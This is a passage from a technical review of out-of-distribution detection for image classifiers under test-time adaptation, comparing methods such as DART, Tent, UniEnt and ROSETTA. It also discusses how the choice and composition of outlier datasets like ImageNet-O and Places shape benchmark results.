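$$\bar{\mathbf{p}}_t = 0.8\,\bar{\mathbf{p}}_{t-1} + 0.2\,\hat{\mathbf{p}}_t,$$
and returns to step 3 for the next batch.

DART keeps separate prototypes for several layers of the network, and an image's final score is the average of its scores from those layers.

Suppose a network has only two features and the first foggy batch contains six images. The known-class images have features (6, 1), (7, 2) and (5, 3) and top probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50. The outliers have features (2, 5), (3, 6) and (1, 7) and top probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. Otsu's threshold falls between 0.50 and 0.85, so DART mistakes the third known-class image for an outlier. The resulting prototypes are (6.5, 1.5) for the known classes and (2.75, 5.25) for the outliers, whereas the true averages are (6, 2) and (2, 6).

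DART then uses these slightly wrong prototypes to score a second batch:

| Image | Features | Distance to known-class prototype | Distance to outlier prototype | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | (7, 2) | 0.71 | 5.35 | 0.12 |
| Known class | (6, 3) | 1.58 | 3.95 | 0.29 |
| Known class | (5, 1) | 1.58 | 4.81 | 0.25 |
| Outlier | (3, 5) | 4.95 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Outlier | (1, 6) | 7.11 | 1.90 | 0.79 |
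| Outlier | (2, 7) | 7.11 | 1.90 | 0.79 |

Otsu's threshold now falls between 0.29 and 0.79, and all six labels are correct. The new group averages are (6, 2) and (2, 6), so the prototypes move to (6.4, 1.6) and (2.6, 5.4). Each further batch like this one removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten batches about a tenth of the error is left.

This correction fails if most of the first labels are reversed. The known-class prototype then sits among the outliers and the outlier prototype among the known-class images. Every score becomes one minus its correct value, and each update reinforces the mistake. DART therefore checks for a reversal every ten batches. It averages the features of the images that softmax confidence currently labels as known. DART swaps the two prototypes if the known-class prototype is more than twice as far from this average as the outlier prototype, and its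 direction is less similar to the average's than the outlier prototype's is.

The check relies on softmax confidence being right more often than wrong. Lee, Yang and colleagues found that this probably failed in one case where the two sets had different severities of corruption. With ImageNet-C at severity 5 and iNaturalist outliers at severity 1, DART's AUROC was 0.003, meaning it ranked almost every pair of known-class and outlier images in the wrong order. With both sets at severity 5, its AUROC was 0.904. They suspect that the heavily corrupted known-class images had lower softmax confidence than the mildly corrupted outliers, which would have prevented the swap. DART did much better when the two sets had different types of corruption at the same severity, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 for every pair of corruption types they tried.

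### DART, OODD and the two metrics

Two other detectors in the same experiments also use the test stream. RTL fits a linear regression that predicts an existing outlier score from an image's features, then uses the regression to adjust that score. OODD keeps one collection of features from the training images and another of features from likely outliers in the stream. It updates only the outlier collection, so its reference for the known classes remains clean. The table compares their average results in the matched test with those of ODIN, the best fixed detector on ImageNet-C.

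| Detector | ImageNet-C, AUROC | ImageNet-C, FPR95 | CIFAR-100-C, AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.800 | 59.3% | 0.645 | 85.1% |
| RTL | 0.783 | 63.8% | 0.623 | 86.7% |
| OODD | 0.737 | 67.6% | 0.836 | 54.4% |
| DART | 0.891 | 19.2% | 0.777 | 52.7% |

On ImageNet-C, DART accepted fewer than a third as many outliers as ODIN at the FPR95 threshold. RTL did worse than ODIN on both benchmarks, so using the test stream doesn't guarantee an improvement.

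Some of DART's advantage is unrelated to corruption, because DART also uses the stream to learn where the current outliers lie. On clean ImageNet images, it reached an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.910 for the best fixed detector.

On CIFAR-100-C, OODD has the higher AUROC, but DART has a slightly lower FPR95. Occasional reversals in ranking could produce this pattern. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for known-class images and outliers, and its AUROC is 0.90 on 85% of batches, but it ranks images in reverse on the other 15%. Its FPR95 is 43% on the first group and almost 100% on the reversed batches, so its AUROC averages 0.78 and its FPR95 averages 52%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.84 on every batch would have a higher FPR95, at 59%.

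DART had some reversed batches in these tests. With Textures as the outliers, its AUROC jumped after the swap under glass blur, snow, fog and contrast changes, so the batches before the swap had lowered the average. Without the check, its average AUROC on CIFAR-100-C fell from 0.777 to 0.743, but its FPR95 rose by only 1.9 points. This fits the explanation, although the paper doesn't report how many batches remained reversed.

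OODD's results also depend on the network. On CIFAR-100-C, it again had a higher AUROC than DART with ViT-Tiny (0.724 to 0.686), but a much lower one with Swin-T (0.538 to 0.813). Lee, Yang and colleagues ran OODD themselves to compare it with their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully than its developers would have.

For ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, OODD stores about 5.3 gigabytes of features and adds computation to each batch equal to 32% of running the network. DART stores 0.04 megabytes and adds 0.02% of computation.

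Lee, Yang and colleagues also gave DART better starting labels by using ODIN's score instead of softmax confidence in the first batch. This raised the average AUROC on corrupted ImageNet images from 0.880 to 0.938 with ResNet-50. They kept softmax confidence as the default because ODIN adds three times the computation of one run of the network.

### Entropy minimisation and the outliers in the batch

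Methods that update the network mostly change its normalisation layers. A batch normalisation layer subtracts each feature's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. At test time, the layer normally uses the mean and standard deviation stored during training. The simplest adaptation replaces them with values from the current test batch, which removes some of the shift that all the images share.

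Tent also adjusts the learned scales and offsets to make the network more confident. For an image with class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, it measures uncertainty by the entropy

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

and changes the layers to reduce the average entropy of the batch. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. This tends to help if the network already leans towards the right class. But a foggy house number has no right class among animals and vehicles, so Tent makes the network more confident in a wrong answer. The house number then looks more like a known-class image to any detector that uses confidence.

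OSTTA, the method of Lee, Das and colleagues, is meant to exclude such images from the update. It discards an image if the adapted model's confidence on it is lower than the original model's. The reasoning is that the model probably shouldn't learn from an image if its confidence on that image falls while its confidence on most others rises.

UniEnt, from Gao and colleagues, uses the suspected outliers as well, but updates the network in the opposite direction on them. It sorts the images by comparing their features in the original network, $g(x)$, with the classifier's weight vector $\mathbf{w}_c$ for each class:

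$$s(x) = \max_c \frac{g(x)\cdot \mathbf{w}_c}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{w}_c\rVert}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the features and the closest class. UniEnt rescales the values in each batch to lie between 0 and 1 and fits a mixture of two Gaussians to them. Images that probably belong to the Gaussian with the higher mean form the presumed known-class set $B_I$, and the others form the presumed outlier set $B_O$. The loss is

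$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UniEnt}} = \frac{1}{|B_I|}\sum_{x\in B_I} H(p(x)) \;-\; \lambda_1 \frac{1}{|B_O|}\sum_{x\in B_O} H(p(x)) \;-\; \lambda_2 H(\bar{p}).$$

Minimising this loss raises confidence on $B_I$ and lowers it on $B_O$. The last term uses $\bar{p}$, the class probabilities averaged over the batch, to discourage the network from assigning every image to the same class. A variant, UniEnt+, replaces the strict division with weights, so an image with a 60% chance of being known counts partly towards both terms.

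Gao and colleagues tested the terms separately on CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C outliers. Tent alone had an AUROC of 0.654. Restricting entropy minimisation to presumed known-class images raised it to 0.818, and also maximising entropy on the presumed outliers raised it to 0.923.

### ROSETTA and the length of the features

When UniEnt sorts an image incorrectly, it applies the wrong update. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* that a two-Gaussian classifier sorted 74.7% of images correctly on CIFAR-10-C but only 55.4% on ImageNet-C. Guessing would give 50% if there were as many outliers as known-class images. Even the best possible entropy threshold sorted only 67.1% correctly on ImageNet-C. Many known-class images would therefore receive the update meant for outliers, which makes the network less confident about them.

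Zhao and colleagues also argue that entropy minimisation has a side effect on the features. Ignoring constant terms, the logit for class $y$ is

$$f_y(x) = \lVert \mathbf{w}_y\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert\cos\theta_y,$$

where $\theta_y$ is the angle between the image's features and the class's weight vector. The weight vectors stay fixed during adaptation. The network can therefore become more confident by turning the features towards the class, which increases $\cos\theta_y$, or simply by making them longer. Suppose an image has logits of 2, 1 and 0, so its top probability is 0.67. Doubling the length of its features gives logits of 4, 2 and 0 and a top probability of 0.87, although the features match the class no better than before.

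In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C experiment, feature lengths stayed stable without adaptation and grew steadily under entropy minimisation. They conclude that this growth weakens the separation between known-class images and outliers, since known-class images normally have longer features. But growth alone isn't enough. If every feature vector doubled in length, the images would keep the same order by largest logit, and AUROC would not change. The separation weakens if outlier features grow more, for example if known-class lengths grow from 10 to 14 and outlier lengths from 6 to 13. This is plausible, because entropy minimisation can raise confidence more on images that start out uncertain.

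Their method, ROSETTA, keeps entropy minimisation on the presumed known-class images and adds two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ang}} = \frac{1}{|B_I|}\sum_{x\in B_I}\left(1-\frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c}\cdot g(x)}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c}\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{|B_O|}\sum_{x\in B_O}\lVert g(x)\rVert_1.$$

The first turns an image's features towards $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$, a running average for its predicted class, without rewarding greater length. The second shrinks the features of presumed outliers by reducing the sum of their absolute values. With $\mathcal{L}_I$ for the entropy loss on presumed known-class images, including the term that spreads predictions across classes, the total is

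$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROSETTA}} = \mathcal{L}_I + \gamma_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{ang}} + \gamma_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}.$$

The table combines results from Gao et al. and Zhao et al. Accuracy is the share of known-class images that the network classifies correctly. The outliers are SVHN-C for the two CIFAR benchmarks and ImageNet-O-C for ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, accuracy | CIFAR-10-C, AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, accuracy | CIFAR-100-C, AUROC | ImageNet-C, accuracy | ImageNet-C, AUROC |
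|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.779 | 53.3% | 0.606 | 28.2% | 0.496 |
| New batch statistics only | 84.2% | 0.804 | 57.2% | 0.725 | 43.6% | 0.559 |
| Tent | 79.4% | 0.654 | 54.7% | 0.650 | 45.8% | 0.513 |
| OSTTA | 84.4% | 0.727 | 60.0% | 0.754 | 47.9% | 0.529 |
| Tent with UniEnt | 84.3% | 0.923 | 59.1% | 0.893 | 47.5% | 0.563 |
| Tent with UniEnt+ | 84.0% | 0.932 | 58.6% | 0.914 | 46.9% | 0.559 |
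| Tent with ROSETTA | 84.3% | 0.938 | 59.4% | 0.915 | 48.0% | 0.574 |

Replacing the batch statistics improved accuracy and detection on all three benchmarks. Tent's further updates lowered AUROC on all three, even on ImageNet-C, where they improved accuracy.

ROSETTA's gains over UniEnt+ are small when both build on Tent. When both build on OSTTA, ROSETTA has higher accuracy but lower AUROC (0.961 against 0.974 on CIFAR-10-C, and 0.931 against 0.954 on CIFAR-100-C). ROSETTA therefore reduces the conflict between classification and detection in some combinations but does not remove it. On ImageNet-C, no method in the table detects outliers much better than chance.

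All of these methods start from a network that was not trained for later adaptation. Meta OOD Learning, which Wu and colleagues tested on gradually changing corruptions, uses training to find starting weights from which a few updates will produce a good detector under a new distribution. The model then makes those updates at test time as conditions change. This could help when conditions change quickly, but it requires control over training, whereas Tent and UniEnt work on an existing network.

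### The trade-off between accuracy and detection

Developers of adaptation methods usually emphasise accuracy on known classes, which can hide poor detection. Li and Shelhamer compared several methods on both accuracy and detection. Two of the methods filter images by the network's output. SoTTA learns only from images with high softmax confidence, while SAR skips images that have high entropy or would make the updates unstable.

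The next table gives their results for CIFAR-10-C with SVHN outliers. The accuracy and AUROC columns don't involve a decision to reject an image. The other columns give the share of known-class images that the method both accepts and classifies correctly, followed by a slash and the share of outliers it rejects.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Method's own filter | Best entropy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
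| Tent | 85.3% | 0.700 | 85.3% / 0% | 70.2% / 59.8% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 0.809 | 81.9% / 9.0% | 66.1% / 78.5% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 0.681 | 61.4% / 68.0% | 73.0% / 44.0% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 0.745 | 52.0% / 52.6% | 69.4% / 65.2% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 0.872 | 68.5% / 77.0% | 65.2% / 89.5% |

SoTTA has the highest accuracy but the lowest AUROC, and the reverse is true of UniEnt. The accuracies differ by less than two points, so comparing accuracy alone would hide a large difference in detection.

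Rejecting outliers also reduces the share of known-class images that the network handles correctly. At the threshold that gives the best average of this share and the share of outliers rejected, UniEnt rejects 89.5% of outliers but handles 65.2% of known-class images correctly, down from 84.6%. With the threshold set to maximise accuracy on known classes, the network rejects almost no outliers.

SAR's filter rejects few outliers, probably because it is meant to keep the updates stable. OSTTA's filter was meant to exclude outliers, but it discards barely half of them. UniEnt's filter does best of the three, though an entropy threshold on UniEnt's adapted network works better. The filter uses the original network's features, so adaptation seems to have separated known-class images and outliers more clearly than the filter that guided it.

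These runs reset the network after each corruption, whereas those of Gao and colleagues carried the updates over. Tent's accuracy was 85.3% with resets and 79.4% without, which suggests that its mistakes accumulate. UniEnt's AUROC was higher without resets, at 0.923 compared with 0.872. The starting network is unlikely to explain these differences, because the two papers report almost identical results for it before adaptation, but other settings may have differed.

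### Sigmoid outputs

Softmax probabilities sum to one, so they must be divided among the known classes even when an image belongs to none of them. Sigmoid outputs give each class a separate probability, so all of them can be low. Li and Shelhamer replaced the softmax with sigmoids and retrained only the last layer, which left accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images almost unchanged.

Switching from softmax to sigmoids raised Tent's AUROC from 0.700 to 0.830 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. The unadapted network's AUROC rose less, from 0.779 to 0.806, so Tent went from making detection worse to making it slightly better.

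The benefit depends on the scoring method. For Tent, the average of the two shares rose from 62.0% to 74.8% with a threshold on the top probability, but fell from 65.0% to 61.4% with a threshold on entropy. This may be because entropy can also be low when every class has a probability near zero, so an image that fits no class may score like one that clearly fits a class.

### When half the batch isn't outliers

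Most of these results come from batches in which half the images are outliers. That proportion matters even before the model learns anything, because batch normalisation makes an image's values depend on the other images in the batch. Suppose a feature is 6 in every known-class image and 2 in every outlier. In a half-and-half batch, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are +1 for known-class images and −1 for outliers. If only 10% of the batch are outliers, the mean is 5.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so the values become +0.33 and −3 respectively.

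Group normalisation and layer normalisation calculate their statistics separately for each image, so they avoid this direct effect. The updates still depend on which images are in the batch. Li and Shelhamer varied the share of outliers in a mix of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-O-C images, without resetting the network between corruptions. In the table, ViT-B/16 is a transformer and the other networks are versions of ResNet-50.

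| Method and normalisation | Accuracy at 25%, 50% and 75% outliers | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, batch | 18.2%, 18.2%, 18.2% | 0.435, 0.435, 0.435 |
| Tent, batch | 7.2%, 5.6%, 4.0% | 0.452, 0.427, 0.392 |
| OSTTA, batch | 40.1%, 38.3%, 35.0% | 0.438, 0.430, 0.419 |
| UniEnt, batch | 36.7%, 35.5%, 32.4% | 0.472, 0.501, 0.536 |
| SAR, batch | 29.6%, 26.3%, 18.4% | 0.414, 0.410, 0.438 |
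| SAR, group | 35.3%, 30.2%, 28.7% | 0.513, 0.517, 0.529 |
| SAR, layer (ViT-B/16) | 54.4%, 53.7%, 55.6% | 0.693, 0.685, 0.710 |

As the share of outliers rose, accuracy fell for every adapted ResNet-50. UniEnt's AUROC rose from 0.472 to 0.536 and SAR with group normalisation also improved slightly, which contradicts Li and Shelhamer's statement that detection consistently worsened. Most of the ResNet-50 detection results are so close to chance that these changes may have little practical meaning.

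Tent can collapse even without outliers. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C with no outliers was 9.6%, about half that of the unadapted network.

SAR's accuracy fluctuated most with batch normalisation and least with layer normalisation. The comparison with layer normalisation also changes the network from a ResNet to a transformer, so it can't show how much of the stability comes from the normalisation.

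Li and Shelhamer also tested bursts of outliers by placing one, two or three batches of only outliers between batches of known-class images. UniEnt's AUROC stayed between 0.503 and 0.506, and that of SAR with group normalisation stayed at 0.476. OSTTA's fell from 0.441 to 0.388 and Tent's from 0.385 to 0.345, though Li and Shelhamer describe the declines overall as minor. In runs with two outlier batches at a time, the loss on outliers fell as adaptation continued, which means the network was becoming more confident about images it should reject.

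A low share of outliers may matter more in everyday use. Gao and colleagues tested UniEnt on CIFAR-100-C with ratios of outliers to known-class images from 1:5 to 1:1. A combined measure of classification and detection changed by only about one point across this range, but even at the lowest ratio, one image in six was an outlier.

Sorting becomes much harder when outliers are rarer than that. Suppose a filter correctly sorts 75% of each group in a batch of 200. If half the images are outliers, it labels 100 images as outliers, of which 25 are known-class images. If only two are outliers, it labels about 51 images as outliers, and all but one or two of them are known-class images. UniEnt would then reduce the network's confidence mostly on images the network should recognise. Otsu's method and a two-Gaussian mixture also fit two groups to every batch, so they may label some known-class images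 as outliers even when the batch contains no outliers.

DART has the same weakness. Lee, Yang and colleagues varied the share of outliers in batches of ImageNet and iNaturalist photographs, which appear to have been uncorrupted. AUROC stayed above 0.93 when outliers made up 20% to 80% of the batch. At 10%, AUROC fell to 0.703, and DART accepted 68.6% of the outliers at the FPR95 threshold.

Their remedy is to start with five balanced batches and then update the prototypes more slowly, keeping 95% of the old position each time instead of 80%. AUROC rose to 0.962 with 10% outliers, and was 0.953 with 5% and 0.892 with 1%. Good prototypes can therefore remain useful when outliers become rare, at least on images like these.

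The remedy includes no method for getting balanced batches at the start. Five balanced batches of 200 images would contain 500 outliers, and a camera that records one outlier in every hundred photographs would have to take about 50,000 photographs to collect that many. Someone would also have to pick out those outliers without a working detector.

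## How the choice of outlier set changes the result

A detector's result also depends on which outliers the researcher uses, even when the corruptions stay the same. Lee, Yang and colleagues kept the known-class images and corruptions fixed in their ImageNet-C experiments and took the outliers from five datasets in turn. The table gives AUROC for five detectors, averaged over the 15 corruption types.

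| Detector | ImageNet-O-C | Places-C | SUN-C | iNaturalist-C | Textures-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.737 | 0.823 | 0.729 |
| ODIN | 0.599 | 0.837 | 0.845 | 0.880 | 0.839 |
| ViM | 0.540 | 0.257 | 0.235 | 0.189 | 0.293 |
| OODD | 0.658 | 0.666 | 0.702 | 0.858 | 0.802 |
| DART | 0.666 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.994 |

Replacing ImageNet-O with iNaturalist raises softmax's AUROC by 0.20. Corruption lowers its average AUROC by 0.14, so the choice of outliers can matter more than whether the images are corrupted.

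DART's FPR95 averages 19.2% across the five sets, but it accepts 68.9% of the ImageNet-O-C images and only 2.6% to 8.7% of the images in each of the other four sets. ODIN has the highest AUROC of the 17 fixed detectors on Places-C, SUN-C and iNaturalist-C, but it ranks seventh on ImageNet-O-C, behind plain softmax.

ViM does worst on iNaturalist-C, which is the easiest set for softmax and ODIN. Under corruption, ViM tends to rank known-class images as more unusual than outliers, so outliers that differ clearly from the known classes can lower its AUROC further. All five detectors separate outliers from known-class images poorly on ImageNet-O-C, where ViM is close to chance.

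On CIFAR-100-C, the best fixed detector also depends on the outlier set. CoRP measures how much of an image's transformed features falls outside the main directions of the training features. It scores highest on SVHN-C (0.805) and Textures-C (0.815), but below softmax on all three sets of scenes. The relative Mahalanobis detector scores highest on two of those sets, and SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, scores highest on the third.

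### Near and far outliers

Researchers often divide outliers into near ones, whose classes resemble the training classes, and far ones, whose classes don't. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues use near sets that show specific objects, such as bottles and apples, and far sets that show digits, textures or scenes. By that standard, all five sets that Lee, Yang and colleagues paired with CIFAR-100-C are far, so the average over them doesn't measure performance on near outliers.

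ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so it is hard to say which outliers are near them. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at how well detectors did on each outlier set and put the harder sets in the near group, which means that near outliers are harder by definition on their ImageNet benchmark.

Near outliers can be easier than far ones for a model that adapts. Li and Shelhamer paired CIFAR-10-C with a far set, SVHN-C, and then with a near one, CIFAR-100-C.

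| Method | Accuracy, SVHN-C | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C | AUROC, SVHN-C | AUROC, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 81.7% | 0.779 | 0.776 |
| Tent | 85.3% | 87.2% | 0.700 | 0.770 |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 86.7% | 0.745 | 0.776 |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 86.7% | 0.681 | 0.777 |
| SAR | 85.5% | 86.8% | 0.809 | 0.803 |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 85.6% | 0.872 | 0.815 |

The unadapted network detects outliers about equally well in the two sets, so most of the differences in the other rows come from adaptation. Tent, which makes the network more confident on every image, lowers AUROC by 0.079 with SVHN-C but by only 0.006 with CIFAR-100-C. UniEnt, which lowers confidence on suspected outliers, raises AUROC by 0.093 with SVHN-C and by 0.039 with CIFAR-100-C.

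UniEnt still has the highest AUROC on the near outliers, CIFAR-100-C. But its FPR95 rises from 61.3% on the far outliers to 79.4% on the near ones, while Tent's falls from 82.7% to 75.1%, so Tent has the better FPR95 of the two on the near outliers.

Li and Shelhamer suggest that updates on CIFAR-100-C images also help with CIFAR-10-C images, or at least don't interfere with them, because the two sets are similar. Batch normalisation may be another reason why similar outliers do less harm. Suppose fog moves a feature's average from 0 to 6 in known-class images. In a batch of only known-class images, the layer would subtract 6 and return their average to 0. If half the batch is near outliers with an average of 5, the layer subtracts 5.5 and leaves the known-class average at 0.5. If half is digits with an average of 2, the layer subtracts 4 and leaves the known-class average at 2, so later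 layers receive values further from those they learned to handle.

This would explain the accuracy results better than the detection results. Tent may preserve the ranking of near outliers because its updates raise confidence on both sets by similar amounts. UniEnt probably does worse on them because its filter compares images with the known classes, and a CIFAR-100 object resembles those classes more than a house number does. Li and Shelhamer don't test either explanation.

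The paper also states that every method rejects fewer outliers when they come from CIFAR-100-C, but its tables contradict this. At the best entropy threshold for each set, Tent rejects 63.9% of CIFAR-100-C images and 59.8% of SVHN-C images. For SoTTA, the figures are 63.5% and 44.0%.

Outliers can reduce accuracy on known classes even when the model isn't used to detect them. Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 87.9% without outliers, 87.2% with near ones and 85.3% with far ones. UniEnt's was 83.8% without outliers and higher with either set, probably because its filter looks for two groups even when the batch contains only known-class images.

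On ImageNet-C, with ImageNet-O-C as the near set and Textures-C as the far one, outliers lowered accuracy for every method. OSTTA's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 38.3% with near outliers and to 35.2% with far ones. SAR with group normalisation barely changed, staying at 31.4% throughout.

### Outliers chosen because they fool a network

ImageNet-O is difficult by design. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built it in three steps:

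1. They took the full ImageNet collection and removed the images in the usual 1,000 classes.
2. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet-50 network assigned to a known class with high confidence. The known classes were a 200-class subset of the usual 1,000.
3. They selected 2,000 clear images by hand.

The filter in step 2 used maximum softmax probability as its outlier score, so it removed the images that this detector would have caught. In the earlier Gaussian example, the detector's AUROC was 0.92 on clean images. The same detector's AUROC falls to about 0.60 if a researcher keeps only the tenth of the outliers with the lowest scores, and to about 0.35 if the researcher keeps only the lowest 2%. An equally good detector whose errors on outliers are unrelated to the first detector's would still have an AUROC of 0.92 on either selection.

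The way the outliers were selected probably helps explain why Li and Shelhamer's unadapted ResNet-50 scored only 0.435 on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-O-C, since a network of the same design was used to choose them. However, the selection used clean images, and corruption changes their scores. The ResNet-50 also classified only 18.2% of the corrupted known-class images correctly, so it may have had little confidence in them. Testing it on clean ImageNet-O, and on corrupted outliers chosen without a network of that design, would help separate the two causes.

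Using another network doesn't necessarily remove the selection effect. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the ImageNet-O images also fool classifiers that played no part in the selection, including a DenseNet-121 whose detection was close to chance. CLIP seems to have less trouble with them. In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) tested a large CLIP model on clean images, using a softmax over each image's similarity to the class names. Its AUROC was 0.913 on ImageNet-O, slightly higher than on two other difficult sets, ImageNet-OOD (0.897) and NINCO (0.888).

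The way ImageNet-O was selected also complicates Li and Shelhamer's comparison of near and far outliers on ImageNet. Unlike Textures, ImageNet-O shows objects similar to the known classes, but it also contains only images that fooled a ResNet-50, so either difference could affect the result.

### Known classes among the outliers

Some supposed outliers show objects from the known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) visually inspected 400 random images from each of several outlier sets for ImageNet. They left out unclear images and counted an image as known if any object from the 1,000 classes was visible, even in the background.

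Outlier sets can overlap with the known classes in two ways. An outlier class may match a known class. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. An outlier image may also contain an object from a known class. Images in the "striped" category of Textures often show zebras, and many pictures of table knives include a plate.

The table gives the share of outliers found to belong to known classes, and the limits this implies for a detector that judges images only by class. As before, if the share is $p$, the highest possible AUROC is $1-p/2$ and the lowest possible FPR95 is $0.95p$.

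| Outlier set | Images with known-class objects | Highest AUROC | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 57% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% | 0.99 | 2% |

SSB-hard contains 980 other classes from the full ImageNet collection, and OpenImage-O is a varied set of photographs from another large collection, Open Images.

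DART's results exceed two of these limits, with an AUROC of 0.930 on Places-C and 0.994 on Textures-C. At the FPR95 threshold, DART rejected 91.3% of the Places-C images, although only about 40.5% of Places images contain no known-class object. It must therefore have rejected at least about 85% of the images that do contain a known-class object, and the test counts those rejections as successes too.

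This doesn't necessarily mean DART made mistakes. The audit counts a small plane in a picture of the sky as a known-class object, though the picture's class could reasonably be "sky". Heavy corruption may also have hidden some background objects. But hayfields and underwater photographs of coral reefs are harder to defend as outliers, because ImageNet has classes for hay and coral reefs. DART probably separated Places from ImageNet partly by the difference between scenes and close-up photographs of objects.

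Overlap can also make a better network look worse. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a picture of a desert road includes a pole, which is a known class. A vision transformer confidently recognised the pole, and this counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and had low confidence, so it received credit for rejecting the picture.

Removing the known-class images from the Places sample lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 19.6 percentage points with softmax and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis detector. The overlap had therefore made the difference between the two detectors look smaller than it was. These tests used uncorrupted images, so removing known-class images from a corrupted set could have a different effect.

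Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid the problem. They inspected every image and kept 5,879 in 64 classes. *ImageNet-OOD* leaves out every class of living thing because ImageNet's labels for them overlap so much. "Herbivore", for example, includes pictures of cattle. *ImageNet-OOD* therefore can't measure how well a detector recognises an unfamiliar animal, whereas more than half of NINCO's classes come from a collection of species photographs.

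### Outliers from a single source

If all the outliers come from one dataset, a detector that adapts can learn the look of that dataset and use it as a sign of an unknown class.

Lee, Yang and colleagues drew the outliers in each batch from more than one dataset. With two datasets, DART still did well, reaching an AUROC of 0.945 for ImageNet-O and Places, 0.912 for Places and SUN, and 0.948 for SUN and Textures. With all five datasets mixed, its AUROC fell to 0.681.

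DART represents all the outliers by one prototype, their average, which works badly if they lie in different directions from the known classes. Suppose the known-class prototype is at (0, 0). Outliers from two datasets at (4, 0) and (0, 4) have their prototype at (2, 2), away from the known-class one. Adding two more datasets at (−4, 0) and (0, −4) moves the outlier prototype to (0, 0). Every image is then equally far from both prototypes, so comparing the distances provides no information.

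A fixed detector doesn't have this problem. If a share $w_j$ of the outliers comes from dataset $O_j$, its AUROC on the mixture is the weighted average of its separate results:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\Big(K, \sum_j w_j O_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{AUROC}(K, O_j).$$

This lets us estimate how softmax would have done on the five-way mixture. The images in this experiment appear to be clean, because softmax scored 0.837 to 0.855 on the two-way mixtures, far above its usual results under corruption. The paper lists ResNet-50 as the network, but GradNorm's results (0.433 to 0.668) fit its average on clean images with RegNetY (0.573) much better than with ResNet-50 (0.871). Softmax averages 0.844 on clean images with ResNet-50 and 0.869 with RegNetY, so with either network it would probably have beaten DART on an equal mixture of the five sets.

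Lee, Yang and colleagues consider such a mixture unlikely in practice, since the outliers a system receives depend on where it operates. They also tested a stream that switched abruptly from one outlier dataset to another, and DART's AUROC fell only modestly at the switches. DART seems to handle many outlier sources better in sequence than all at once.

### Grading outliers by content and appearance

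Far outliers often differ from known-class images in appearance as well as content, so the labels "near" and "far" combine two differences. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the two separately in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They also argue that no sharp line separates known classes from unknown ones, so their benchmark, IS-OOD, grades outliers by distance.

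The method uses CLIP, which places images and captions in the same feature space. Captions are easy to edit, so the researchers could change the subject ("a photo of a dog" to "a photo of a cat") or the style ("a photo of a dog" to "a sketch of a dog"). From such captions they learned a rotation matrix $W$ that puts the subject in the first half of the rotated features and the style in the second half. They then applied it to the features $f$ of an image:

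$$f_{\text{sem}} = (fW)_{1:\,l/2}, \qquad f_{\text{cov}} = (fW)_{l/2+1:\,l},$$

where $l$ is the number of features. An image's semantic distance compares its first half with those of the ImageNet images, and its covariate distance does the same with the second half. In practice, they used the distance to the tenth-closest image to reduce noise. Dividing each distance into eight levels sorted 11.6 million images from the full ImageNet collection into an 8 × 8 grid.

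To summarise a detector's response, they averaged its AUROC $x_i$ at each level $i$ and calculated the slope of a straight line through the eight averages:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \left|\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}(x_i-\bar{x})(i-4.5)}{\sum_{i=1}^{8}(i-4.5)^2}\right|.$$

With a ResNet-50 and clean images, softmax gained 5.59 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) per semantic level, or about 39 points from the first level to the last. It lost 1.95 points per covariate level. Nearest neighbours gained the most per semantic level, at 6.64 points, while GradNorm gained only 1.27. GradNorm's result on an outlier set may therefore depend less on how unfamiliar the set's classes are.

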